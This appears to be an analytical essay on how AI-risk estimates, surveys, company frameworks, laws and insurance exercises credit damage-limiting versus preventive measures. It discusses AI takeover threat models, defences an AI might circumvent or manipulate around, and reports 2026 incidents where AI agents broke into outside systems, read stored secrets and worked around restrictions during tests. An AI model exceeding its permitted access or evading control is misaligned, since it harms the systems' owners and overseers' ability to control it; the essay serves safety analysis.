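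Dividing the forecast for extinction by the forecast for catastrophe roughly estimates the chance that an AI catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone, which is 25% for the experts and about 18% for the superforecasters. A ratio of medians need not match any individual's view, but the two groups seem to have roughly agreed about how often a catastrophe would end in extinction, even though they differed almost sixfold about how likely a catastrophe was. The extinction forecasts, which differ almost eightfold, don't show on their own that most of the disagreement was about the likelihood of a catastrophe.

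Together, the two forecasts can also reflect the effect of some damage-limiting measures. If shelters and food reserves halved the experts' 25% chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction, their extinction forecast would fall from 3% to 1.5%, while their catastrophe forecast would stay at 12%. But a vaccine programme that cut the toll of a catastrophe from 40% of humanity to 20% would save 1.6 billion people without changing either forecast, unless the lower toll also made extinction less likely.

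### Futures between the best and the worst

Maxipok works best if possible futures fall into two groups, one very good and the other nearly worthless. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) call this assumption Dichotomy and reject it. They imagine that terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1% chance of causing human extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make every later period of civilisation 5% less valuable. Under Maxipok, the world government is the better choice, even though it would lose about five times as much value as it would save.

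Their calculation separates the two effects. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if nobody acts, and K₀ the average value of the future if humanity avoids one. With an action, these become P₁ and K₁. If the value after an existential catastrophe is zero, the action gains

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The left-hand term is the gain from making existential catastrophe less likely, and the right-hand term is the gain from improving the futures in which humanity avoids one. If the best future is worth 100 points, the world government's left-hand term is 1 point and its right-hand term is -5, for a net loss of 4 points.

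Dichotomy would make the right-hand term negligible, and MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for it. The first is Bostrom's suggestion that any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually approach the best possible one. They reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is morally best and not care, or could deliberately avoid finding out. The second is that goodness has a ceiling, so most futures in which humanity survives would end up near it. They reply that badness has no corresponding floor, since a future full of suffering can always get worse. The third is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than anything else people are likely to do with them, which would make every other future nearly worthless by comparison. They are undecided about this argument, but point out that different groups could control different parts of space. If a third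 of the resources went to the best use, the future would have about a third of the greatest possible value.

MacAskill and Assadi also answer the worry that the effects of anything short of an existential catastrophe will fade over time. For instance, advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by storing copies of itself and checking that its goals had not changed. They think some such arrangement is at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. They recommend working on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand.

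Defenders of maxipok have some good replies. A rule of thumb can be worth using despite a counterexample if it still gives better answers than the other rules people would use. Most ways of locking in a bad future may also destroy more than 90% of the future's value, so they would already count as existential catastrophes. And rival governments could probably agree to avoid human extinction more easily than they could agree on which of two surviving civilisations was 5% better.

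These replies seem strong enough to keep maxipok as a rough guide to which problems matter most, but they give weaker support for using it to score damage-limiting measures. Such measures often turn a terrible outcome into a merely bad one, a change that a two-category scale ignores. Agreement may also be easier than the world government example suggests, since people with very different ideals can agree that fewer deaths and less suffering would be better.

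A graded scale would need one more term, however. The formula above treats every existential catastrophe as worth zero, so it gives no credit for making one less bad. Let L₀ be the average value of the future after an existential catastrophe, and L₁ its value with the measure in place. The gain is then

(P₁ − P₀) × (K₀ − L₀) + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀) + (1 − P₁) × (L₁ − L₀)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI permanently takes control, which would leave the future worth nothing instead of 100 points. A measure that raised the value of the future after a takeover to 20 points, perhaps by ensuring the AI left people a habitable region of their own, would add 10% of 20, or 2 points, of expected value. A preventive measure that cut the chance of takeover from 10% to 8% would also add 2 points. The preventive measure would lower an estimate of existential risk by a fifth, while the other measure probably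 wouldn't lower it at all.

### Making a loss of control less bad

In *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016), Lukas Gloor proposed working directly on that last term. He was concerned that an AI pursuing some goal of its own might create vast amounts of suffering as a side effect. For example, it might run detailed simulations of evolution to learn about other intelligent life, and the simulated creatures might be able to suffer. It might also build large numbers of digital workers that could suffer. An AI indifferent to suffering would do either for even a slight advantage. Gloor wanted developers to look for "fail-safe" measures that would make such outcomes less likely if they lost control of an AI.

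Part of his case was that steering away from the worst futures might be much easier than reaching a very good one. A very good future requires the right people to build the AI, choose good values, specify them correctly and avoid a long list of technical mistakes. He also thought that people with many different moral views could support the work, and that hardly anyone was doing it.

Gloor's examples include a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, that would take over if the main goal failed certain safety checks. Another is to run early experiments with "dummy goals" that would do relatively little harm if an AI unexpectedly became very powerful while pursuing them. He acknowledged that people would have to agree on the safety checks, that the backup would have to start at the right moment, and that developers who weren't worried about losing control would have little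 reason to adopt these measures.

He was especially worried about "near misses", in which developers almost succeed. An AI meant to fill the universe with happy people might, because of a mistake in its goal, fill it with miserable ones. An AI with a goal unrelated to living things would have no reason to do that, although it might still cause suffering while pursuing its goal. Preventive work could therefore make failures less common but worse on average. Suppose it cut the chance of failure from 10% to 8%, but turned a tenth of the remaining failures into near misses worth −1,000 points each instead of zero. The future would gain 2 points from the lower chance of failure and lose 8 from the near misses, but an estimate of existential risk would include only the gain.

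In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Baumann describes a broader programme that aims to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, whether or not developers keep control of their AI. It includes fail-safe measures and research on conflicts between AI systems. For example, an AI might threaten to create suffering to extort a rival, so researchers could try to make such threats less attractive and less likely to be carried out. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* gives a related reason to look beyond control, warning that an AI aligned with present values could make society's moral mistakes permanent.

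Baumann argues that this work will probably stay neglected, because businesses have an economic reason to make AI do what they want but little reason to guard against astronomical suffering. He also expects preventing particular bad outcomes to be somewhat easier than aligning AI with human values in general. He concedes that the difference could be small if the hard part is guaranteeing anything about an advanced AI's behaviour.

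A commenter on Baumann's essay objects that general methods often solve specific problems too, as a search engine uses the same algorithms for very different queries. If so, ordinary alignment research might also be the best way to prevent the worst outcomes. Baumann answers that alignment methods could serve any goal, but that people will use them for human values or profit, so alignment research will differ in practice from work on preventing the worst outcomes.

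One commenter, who says he proposed the fail-safe ideas in Gloor's paper, now considers most of them inapplicable and too "clumsy" compared with the most promising alignment research. He prefers work on bargaining and threats. He still thinks near misses are the main danger, since the worst failures wouldn't arise if nobody had tried to align AI. Baumann isn't sure, because a completely misaligned AI could also cause suffering by accident or fight with other AIs.

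We should therefore be cautious about giving credit to any particular fail-safe measure. The proposed backup goals are ten years old, and their apparent inventor no longer recommends most of them. But the point about scoring doesn't depend on them. If a loss of control has a 10% chance and would be worth −200 points on average, a measure that raised that average to zero would gain 20 points. Halving the chance of losing control would gain 15, because it would replace −200 with 100 in 5% of cases. If we scored both measures by their effect on existential risk, only prevention would get credit, although the fail-safe measure is better on these figures.

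The choice of −200 is a moral judgement as well as a prediction. Sotala and Gloor (2017) discussed how much priority different value systems would give to avoiding such suffering. Someone who gives suffering no special weight, and doubts that digital workers could suffer, might put the average close to zero, in which case the fail-safe measure would gain almost nothing.

Greaves gives an example of suffering that even a very broad definition of existential catastrophe can miss. A sadist creates an enormous number of people this century, all of whom live in constant torture, but dies without successors, and life returns to normal after 2200. The loss could be as great as that from extinction, but Bostrom's definition would probably exclude it because it isn't permanent in the usual sense. Greaves considers the case unrealistic and thinks excluding it might help people focus on more plausible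 dangers. An analyst who excluded it would need a separate score for measures against temporary suffering.

### Resilience against a more capable AI

Developers would have to build fail-safe measures into an AI before losing control of it. Shutdown systems, shelters and stockpiles would be harder to make effective, because an AI might look for ways around them. It might also anticipate people's plans for survival, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note of deliberate attackers in general. These measures would seem useless against an AI far more capable than any human.

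One reply to this objection is that resilience can raise the level of capability an AI needs to take over. *Building global resilience to AI risks*, published by Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises philanthropists, calls this level the "takeover threshold". Its suggestions include training officials to resist blackmail, closing gaps in pandemic defences that an AI could exploit, and keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons. It also suggests guaranteeing misaligned AI systems some resources, so they have less to gain from seizing everything.

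The reply holds even if the measures fail against some AIs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI attempts a takeover, and that it could beat today's defences in 60% of those cases but improved defences in only 45%. Improving the defences would then cut the chance of a successful takeover from 6% to 4.5%. They still wouldn't stop the most capable AIs, but they would remove a quarter of the risk by stopping AIs that could beat today's defences but not the improved ones.

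How much credit these measures deserve depends on how likely it is that an AI attempting a takeover would be able to succeed without them but not with them. The benefit would be tiny if AIs usually waited until they could beat almost any defence, but it could be large if some tried earlier, either because they miscalculated or because they expected developers to replace them soon. We have no good data on this, and capability is not really a single scale. An AI might be brilliant at hacking but poor at organising factories, so a defence could work well against one system and fail against another that was no more capable overall.

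In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) makes the more ambitious argument that some defences can rely on physical and mathematical limits that greater intelligence can't overcome. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic code from equipment under human control, and power stations could have manual shutdown systems that no cyberattack could bypass. The aim is to make a loss of control "extremely costly" to reverse rather than "impossible". He also expects strong defences to make a takeover harder to plan, which might deter an AI from trying.

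This would matter even for an estimate that counted only existential catastrophe, because a loss of control that people could reverse, however much harm it did, would often not count as existential. But a cryptographic lock doesn't help if the AI can persuade the person who holds the key. Gruetzemacher accepts that manipulation would remain a danger, and that experts would need an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep recovery possible. The AI could prevent recovery by undermining a single condition they had missed. He also doubts that any existing organisation is clearly able to manage such a large project. His claim that resilience is "highly tractable" therefore seems more convincing for individual safeguards than for a guarantee that people could always regain control.

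Raising the threshold might also only postpone a takeover. If the relevant capabilities doubled every six months, AI would reach a tenfold higher threshold about 20 months later. That delay would lower the estimated chance of takeover by a fixed date, such as 2030, even if takeover remained just as likely in the long run. It would reduce the long-run risk only if people used the time well, for instance to solve alignment or to agree on limits to AI development. An analyst should therefore estimate the chance of takeover both by a fixed date and over the long run, and explain what the estimates assume people would do with the extra time.

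## What do AI risk models, surveys, company frameworks and laws give credit for?

Most published estimates of AI risk cover disasters far smaller than extinction, so a measure that saves half the victims could in principle change them, depending on what they measure. If a risk model calculates expected loss, Measure S gets the same credit as Measure P. If a survey sorts harm into broad levels, S gets credit only when it moves a disaster from one level to another. Company safety frameworks mostly depend on how capable an AI system is, which a stockpile of masks and vaccines doesn't change.

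### Risk models

SaferAI, an organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk, published a detailed method for calculating AI risk in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply three numbers: how often somebody or something sets off a dangerous chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the harm it then does. For deliberate misuse, they split the first number into how many attackers there are and how many attempts each makes in a year. The method has six steps:

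1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks this gave 560 combinations, so analysts keep a small set that represents the rest.
2. Break each scenario into parts that an expert could estimate.
3. Estimate each part for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from historical data where possible.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks.
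5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if the attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation into a yearly chance of at least one successful incident and an expected yearly loss.

Damage limitation enters through the harm that a successful attack does. Suppose ten criminal groups each attack hospitals twice a year, each attack has a 5% chance of success, and each success does $100 million of damage. The expected damage is

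10 × 2 × 5% × $100 million = $100 million a year

One measure, such as better passwords, halves the chance that an attack succeeds. Another, such as reliable backups, halves the damage when one does.

| | No measure | Better passwords | Backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one successful attack in a year | 64% | 40% | 64% |
| Expected damage in a year | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
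| Chance of at least $200 million of damage in a year | 26% | 9% | 2% |

The first two rows come from Step 6. An analyst who reported only the chance of a successful attack would give the backups no credit, while one who reported expected damage would rate the two measures equally. The backups do better on the third row, because they raise the number of successful attacks needed to do $200 million of damage from two to four.

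SaferAI's simulation doesn't produce the third row because it doesn't simulate which attacks succeed in a given year. It repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain number, such as a success chance of 4% or 7%, and calculates the average loss those values imply. If an analyst using this method is 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year, the chance that actual damage exceeds $1 billion in a given year could be quite different. In the running example, the average would be the same under P and S, so it wouldn't show that a disaster under P kills twice as many people.

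Murray and colleagues acknowledge this gap and list a second layer of simulation, to account for chance, as a possible extension. They also warn that their method probably underestimates fat-tailed risks, and they recommend modelling those separately.

The method also covers prevention in more detail than damage limitation. Analysts split the probability that an attack succeeds into many small steps, partly to see which safeguards would matter most, so they can enter a security patch at the exact step it blocks. The benefit of restoring hospital computers faster has to go into a single figure for damage per attack, which is harder for others to check. The calculation still credits both measures fairly, but a sceptical reader may find the patch's benefit easier to believe.

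A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Expected damage was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine. It was higher still with a hypothetical system that could solve every task in the two benchmarks the paper used.

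They then asked how much of the change came from each of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. Because the factors multiply, a factor's share of an increase depends on logarithms. If all four factors grow or stay the same, then

share = ln(growth in the factor) ÷ ln(growth in expected damage)

Suppose AI doubled the number of attackers, raised the chance of success by half, doubled the damage per success and left the number of attempts per attacker unchanged. Expected damage would be six times as high. On a logarithmic scale, the number of attackers and the damage per success would each account for 39% of the increase, and the chance of success for 23%.

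None of the four factors was the main driver across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver, partly because attackers who try more often are more likely to get caught. AI therefore seems to affect the size of the damage as well as the number of successful attacks, so an estimate of how often attacks succeed would leave out part of its effect.

However, these shares are a poor guide to which measure deserves more credit. Halving the damage per attack halves the expected loss even in a scenario where AI has no effect on the damage. The choice of measure should depend on how much it costs to halve each factor, which the shares don't reflect.

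The evidence for the damage figures is also weak. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effects of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%.

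In two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce expected damage. The explanation the language model gave was that current AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, which is possible. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the original estimates, and trimming the high end of a lopsided range lowers its average, so the apparent benefit may come partly from the shape of the ranges. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

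Some comparisons can be valid despite these errors. If backups would halve the damage from ransomware, they would halve the expected loss whether that loss is $10 million or $10 billion. An analyst can therefore compare two measures against the same attack without knowing the expected loss. To compare backups with a vaccine stockpile, the analyst would need to know how large each risk is.

### Expert surveys

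For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. It was a Delphi study, meaning that after each of the first two rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and could revise their own. The survey covered 24 risks, including dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic.

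They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations added no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they made cost-effective efforts to address those risks. The chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities was 21.5% under business as usual and 12% under pragmatic mitigations. For weapons and cyberattacks, it was 21% and 12%. With the severity levels scored from 1 to 5, mean severity was lower under pragmatic mitigations for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points.

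The harm levels are very wide. Substantial harm includes 1 to 99 casualties, severe harm runs up to a million deaths, and catastrophic harm means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparably bad, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The disaster in the running example kills exactly 1,000,000 people, so it counts as severe with or without Measure S. S would get full credit for preventing a catastrophe if it cut the toll from 1,100,000 to 550,000, but no credit if it cut the toll from ten million to five million, which would save far more lives but still leave a catastrophe.

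A measure that cut a death toll from 900,000 to 1,000 would also earn no credit, because both tolls are rated severe. Mean severity is a poor substitute for expected loss, because a fall from catastrophic to severe counts for one point, the same as a fall from minor to negligible. The scale for money also has a gap, since severe losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic ones start at $100 billion. If a measure reduced a loss from $120 billion to $50 billion, experts would have no level for the smaller loss.

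The published averages can't show whether experts expected the mitigations to make harm rarer or smaller. The table shows two ways to get from 21.5% to 12% with the same fall in mean severity. Only those two percentages come from the survey. The others are invented, chosen so that mean severity starts close to the reported 3.49 and falls by 0.44, the median fall across the 24 risks.

| Level of harm | Business as usual | Harm becomes rarer | Harm becomes smaller |
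|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 21.5% | 12% | 12% |
| Severe | 29.5% | 27.5% | 21.5% |
| Substantial | 31% | 31% | 31.5% |
| Minor | 13% | 13% | 30% |
| Negligible | 5% | 16.5% | 5% |
| Mean severity | 3.50 | 3.06 | 3.06 |

Making harm rarer turns some of the worst cases into negligible ones, while making it smaller leaves the chance of negligible harm at 5% but drops many cases by a level. Saeri and colleagues have made the full distributions public, so a reader could use them to tell these two patterns apart.

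Even the full distributions wouldn't settle the question, because experts didn't say how many separate events they had in mind. Suppose an expert expects three epidemics that each kill 400,000 people, or 1.2 million in total. Preventing one would lower the total to 800,000, and limiting each to 250,000 deaths would lower it to 750,000. Either way, the expert would move their points from catastrophic to severe.

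The experts may not have had particular measures in mind, either. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, to avoid steering the answers, and did not ask which measures would work. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. Mean severity fell by about the same amount for risks as different as unemployment and biological weapons, which suggests that some experts may have lowered their estimates by a standard amount for "mitigation" in general.

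The levels of risk also need caution, because the respondents were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues note that such people may be more worried than other experts. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. A more useful survey for scoring would name one measure, such as a vaccine stockpile, and ask experts how many events they expect, and how much harm each would do, with and without that measure.

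### Company frameworks

Many AI companies publish a safety framework, a policy for handling catastrophic risks from their most advanced systems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Companies revise these frameworks often, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version that the paper scored.

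Most frameworks use capability thresholds. If a system can do some dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, for instance, is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Measure S doesn't affect whether a system reaches such a threshold. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, and that decision-makers need its output, in units of harm and likelihood. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* similarly notes that many frameworks don't explicitly link capabilities to their real-world effects.

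Companies have good reason to rely on capabilities, because they can test a system before releasing it but can't test whether hospitals in fifty countries would cope with an epidemic. A capability threshold also stops a company from treating a government's stockpile as permission to release a more dangerous system. But a framework based on capabilities can't show how much safer the stockpile would make the public. Stelling and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 companies made little or no commitment to track risk factors outside their own systems, such as the skills of potential attackers. If a new vaccine made biological attacks far less deadly, most of these frameworks would have no place to record it.

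The safeguards that frameworks require are also mostly preventive. Stelling and colleagues sort them into three groups. The first is "containment", meaning security against the theft or escape of a model. This is narrower than the sense used so far, which includes barriers and shutdown systems. The second is safeguards against misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The third is evidence that a system is safe even if those safeguards are insufficient. Some misuse safeguards can also limit damage, because a company that monitors use of its system might notice an attack in progress and cut off the attacker's access.

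Some companies describe the harm they want to avoid. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Google DeepMind refers to "severe harm" without defining it.

None of these definitions gives Measure S any credit in the running example, since 500,000 deaths is well above both numerical thresholds. A measure would have to save more than 99.8% of the victims to bring a million-death disaster below 2,000 deaths, and 99.99% to meet xAI's threshold. The undefined threshold is worse for scoring, because nobody outside the company can work out whether a measure would bring a disaster below it.

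The definitions also lack a probability. A company that wants to avoid thousands of deaths hasn't said whether it would accept a 1% chance of them or only one in a million. American aviation rules, as Murray and colleagues explain, do require that failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Stelling and colleagues found no AI company that expressed its tolerance for risk as probability multiplied by severity. They gave Meta, OpenAI and Magic 10% on this criterion for describing severe harm in numbers or hoping to quantify risks later.

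A company's score for writing a detailed framework doesn't show whether it treats damage limitation fairly. Two companies with low overall scores accounted for severity. NVIDIA defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability, so a measure that halved severity would halve the risk score. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high. But Stelling and colleagues noted that NVIDIA's formula doesn't seem to connect to any particular scenario of harm, and that Cohere doesn't rate the steps by which harm would happen.

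A framework can also give damage limitation too much credit. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk require the harm to be severe and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. If a better recovery plan made it possible to remedy a slow-moving harm, that harm would no longer meet the criteria and the company could stop tracking it, even though people would still suffer until the recovery was complete.

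Company frameworks are weakest on loss of control. xAI does not set a risk tolerance for it, and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for misaligned AI exploratory and attaches no criteria for accepting the risk. Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, has proposed grading loss of control by severity and duration, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. On a scale like this, an emergency shutdown could get credit for turning a strict loss of control into a bounded one, even if it did nothing to stop AI systems from disobeying. It would get no credit for an improvement within the same grade.

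### Laws

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk as the risk that an advanced AI system will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the thresholds at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

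Half a million deaths is far above either threshold, so these laws would still cover the disaster with Measure S in place. A measure that cut the number of people killed or seriously injured from 120 to 40 would bring an incident below both thresholds. Because the laws count deaths and serious injuries together, saving the life of a patient who remained seriously injured would not change the count.

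This is less of a problem in a law than in a risk estimate. The thresholds determine which dangers the law covers, and a low threshold sensibly keeps a disaster that kills 500,000 people in scope. It would be a mistake, though, to use the same threshold as a score and conclude that a measure is worthless because the remaining harm is still illegal or catastrophic.

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, in almost the same words as the ISO/IEC safety guide, so a measure that only reduces severity can earn credit under it. The Act's Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to show that they comply, calls for estimates of both probability and severity for the most serious risks. This makes the Code more favourable to damage limitation than a list of capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi,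 Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also counts any measure that lowers either the likelihood or the severity of harm as mitigation.

Much of the effect of these rules depends on what companies write in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that the Code requires companies to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A company that promised a working emergency shutdown might therefore be fined for not having one. But Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation, and many frameworks use wording that is hard to violate, such as "may consider".

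### Pricing disaster scenarios

Ziosi and colleagues leave insurance out of their definition of mitigation, because moving a loss from one party to another doesn't make it smaller. Insurers can still help measure severity, since they have to estimate how much a disaster would cost. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) proposed that the US government ask insurers to price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorism.

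The existing exercise is part of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Once a year, the Treasury describes a terrorist attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and has them assume that cloud service returns within 168 hours. All but small insurers must take part, and the programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

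Insurers assume the attack happens and estimate the resulting losses. Their estimates would halve if a measure halved the damage, but would stay the same even if the attack became half as likely. The exercise therefore has the opposite bias from an estimate of only the probability of disaster.

It could also show what a particular damage-limiting measure is worth. The Treasury could ask insurers to estimate the cost of the cloud attack if service returned after 168 hours and if it returned after 72. If the estimates were $30 billion and $18 billion, faster recovery would save $12 billion per attack. That saving would be worth an average of $120 million a year if such an attack had a 1% chance of happening each year, or $12 million if the chance were 0.1%. Someone other than the insurers would have to supply the probability.

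The proposal builds on a more theoretical paper in which insurers would estimate both. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, write the total loss over a period as

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Here N is the number of disasters, which depends on chance, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If the size of a loss doesn't depend on how many disasters happen, the expected total loss is the expected number of disasters multiplied by the average loss. Measure P halves the expected number, and measure S halves the average loss. The assumption of independence may not hold for AI, because a more capable system could make disasters both more common and larger.

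Carpenter and colleagues worry more about disasters that nobody has imagined, because no one can estimate N or Z for those. They want one group to write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurers to assign probabilities and losses, repeating the process so that fewer disasters remain unimagined. They also want the scenarios to include what people might do to limit the harm. This would make damage-limiting measures more likely to get credit, because an insurer can't price the benefit of a backup system that the scenario leaves out.

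The choice of scenarios could still distort the results. An attack on a cloud provider makes backups look valuable and a vaccine stockpile look worthless, while an epidemic does the reverse. Analysts can't rank measures from a few scenarios unless they also decide how much of the total risk each one represents.

Insurers' figures also leave out many losses. They cover only what insurers and the government would have to pay under certain commercial policies, so a death may appear only as a claim, or not at all if the victim had no relevant cover. In the Atlanta scenario, insurers could count only medical expenses when estimating workers' injury claims. An estimate of insured losses might therefore include only a small part of the benefit of Measure S, which saves 500,000 lives in the running example.

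Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI disasters might be much larger than terrorist attacks and might set off further disasters, but they argue that many of the losses would still be familiar. An insurer that has priced a cyberattack on a cloud provider already knows something about the cost of a similar attack by an AI system. They also point out that in 2001 many people thought terrorism was uninsurable. These are good reasons to try the exercise, which costs little money, but weaker reasons to trust its figures for a disaster that would bankrupt the insurers.

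Records of real incidents would let analysts check such figures. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends a federal database of AI incidents to supply the missing data on how often losses happen and how large they are. The database would be more useful for scoring damage-limiting measures if each entry also recorded what stopped the incident, how quickly, and how much harm it had done by then.

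## How much damage can containment and resilience prevent?

The running example assumes that Measure S halves the death toll. Whether a real measure could do that often depends on how quickly people can stop an incident and how fast the harm grows until they do.

Suppose an incident does 1 unit of harm on its first day, and the harm it does doubles each day after that. If responders stop it after 10 days, it has done 1,023 units of harm. If they stop it after 5 days, it has done 31, so halving the response time prevents 97% of the harm. If the incident instead does 1 unit of harm every day, the totals are 10 and 5, and halving the response time prevents half of the harm.

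Many incidents would fall somewhere between these patterns. If the daily harm doubles every T days, the share of the harm that remains after cutting the response time from 10 days to 5 is

1 / (1 + 2^(5/T))

The share is 3% if the harm doubles daily, 15% if it doubles every two days, 33% if it doubles every five days and 41% if it doubles every ten. As growth slows further, the share approaches the 50% of the steady case.

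When harm doubles daily, stopping an incident one day sooner roughly halves the total, which is all that S does. But faster growth leaves less time to act. Deaths go from one to a million in about 20 doublings, which takes 20 days if they double daily and 20 hours if they double hourly. A committee that met the morning after an incident began could prevent nearly all the deaths if they doubled daily, but would probably meet too late if they doubled hourly.

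These figures assume that responders can stop the harm completely and that it would otherwise have kept growing. If ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, has locked every vulnerable machine by day 4, stopping it on day 5 instead of day 10 prevents little damage. An emergency shutdown limits only the harm that depends on the AI system still running. Switching off a chatbot that helped someone design a pathogen does nothing for people already infected, so an analyst would have to credit the shutdown and the vaccine stockpile with reducing different parts of the harm.

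### Harm and delay in the 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI models from several companies broke into real computer systems during tests. These incidents provide some evidence about how quickly developers notice and act on a problem.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained access to credentials and some internal data. They also got into a customer's systems at Modal Labs and a user's account at a third service. They read 956 stored secrets within OpenAI's own systems.

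OpenAI had received warnings well before this. On June 27, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious activity by the agents, and the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Another team had noticed related behaviour about a month earlier. On July 19, 22 days after the alert, the agents broke further into OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but we can't tell how much of the harm a halt in June would have prevented.

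Anthropic took longer, about seven months, to notice one of its incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests that should have been offline. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in one case a model uploaded a malicious software package. In others, models attacked outside systems. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity. That search missed a case from January, which Anthropic found only in August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

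Google's Gemini models broke into three companies' servers in May, during a test by an outside security firm. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reported that the models apparently retrieved no information. Google publicly confirmed the incident four months later, in September, but may have known about it much sooner.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified the agencies, and briefed the White House.

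None of these incidents came close to the disasters that S is meant to limit, but we can't credit containment for that. We have no comparable incidents without containment, and the models may have had no reason to do more harm. OpenAI attributed its agents' actions to attempts to complete their cybersecurity tests. An AI system or a human attacker trying to cause as much damage as possible could have used the same access to do more harm.

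The delays are more worrying than the harm. If harm doubled every week and nothing else stopped it, it would grow about a billionfold in seven months. The known cases may also make detection look faster than it is, because the record omits incidents that nobody has found yet.

### How much faster companies can stop a model

OpenAI has since built a central system for halting its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is also designed to stop output if it fails, so a breakdown should not leave the models running unsupervised.

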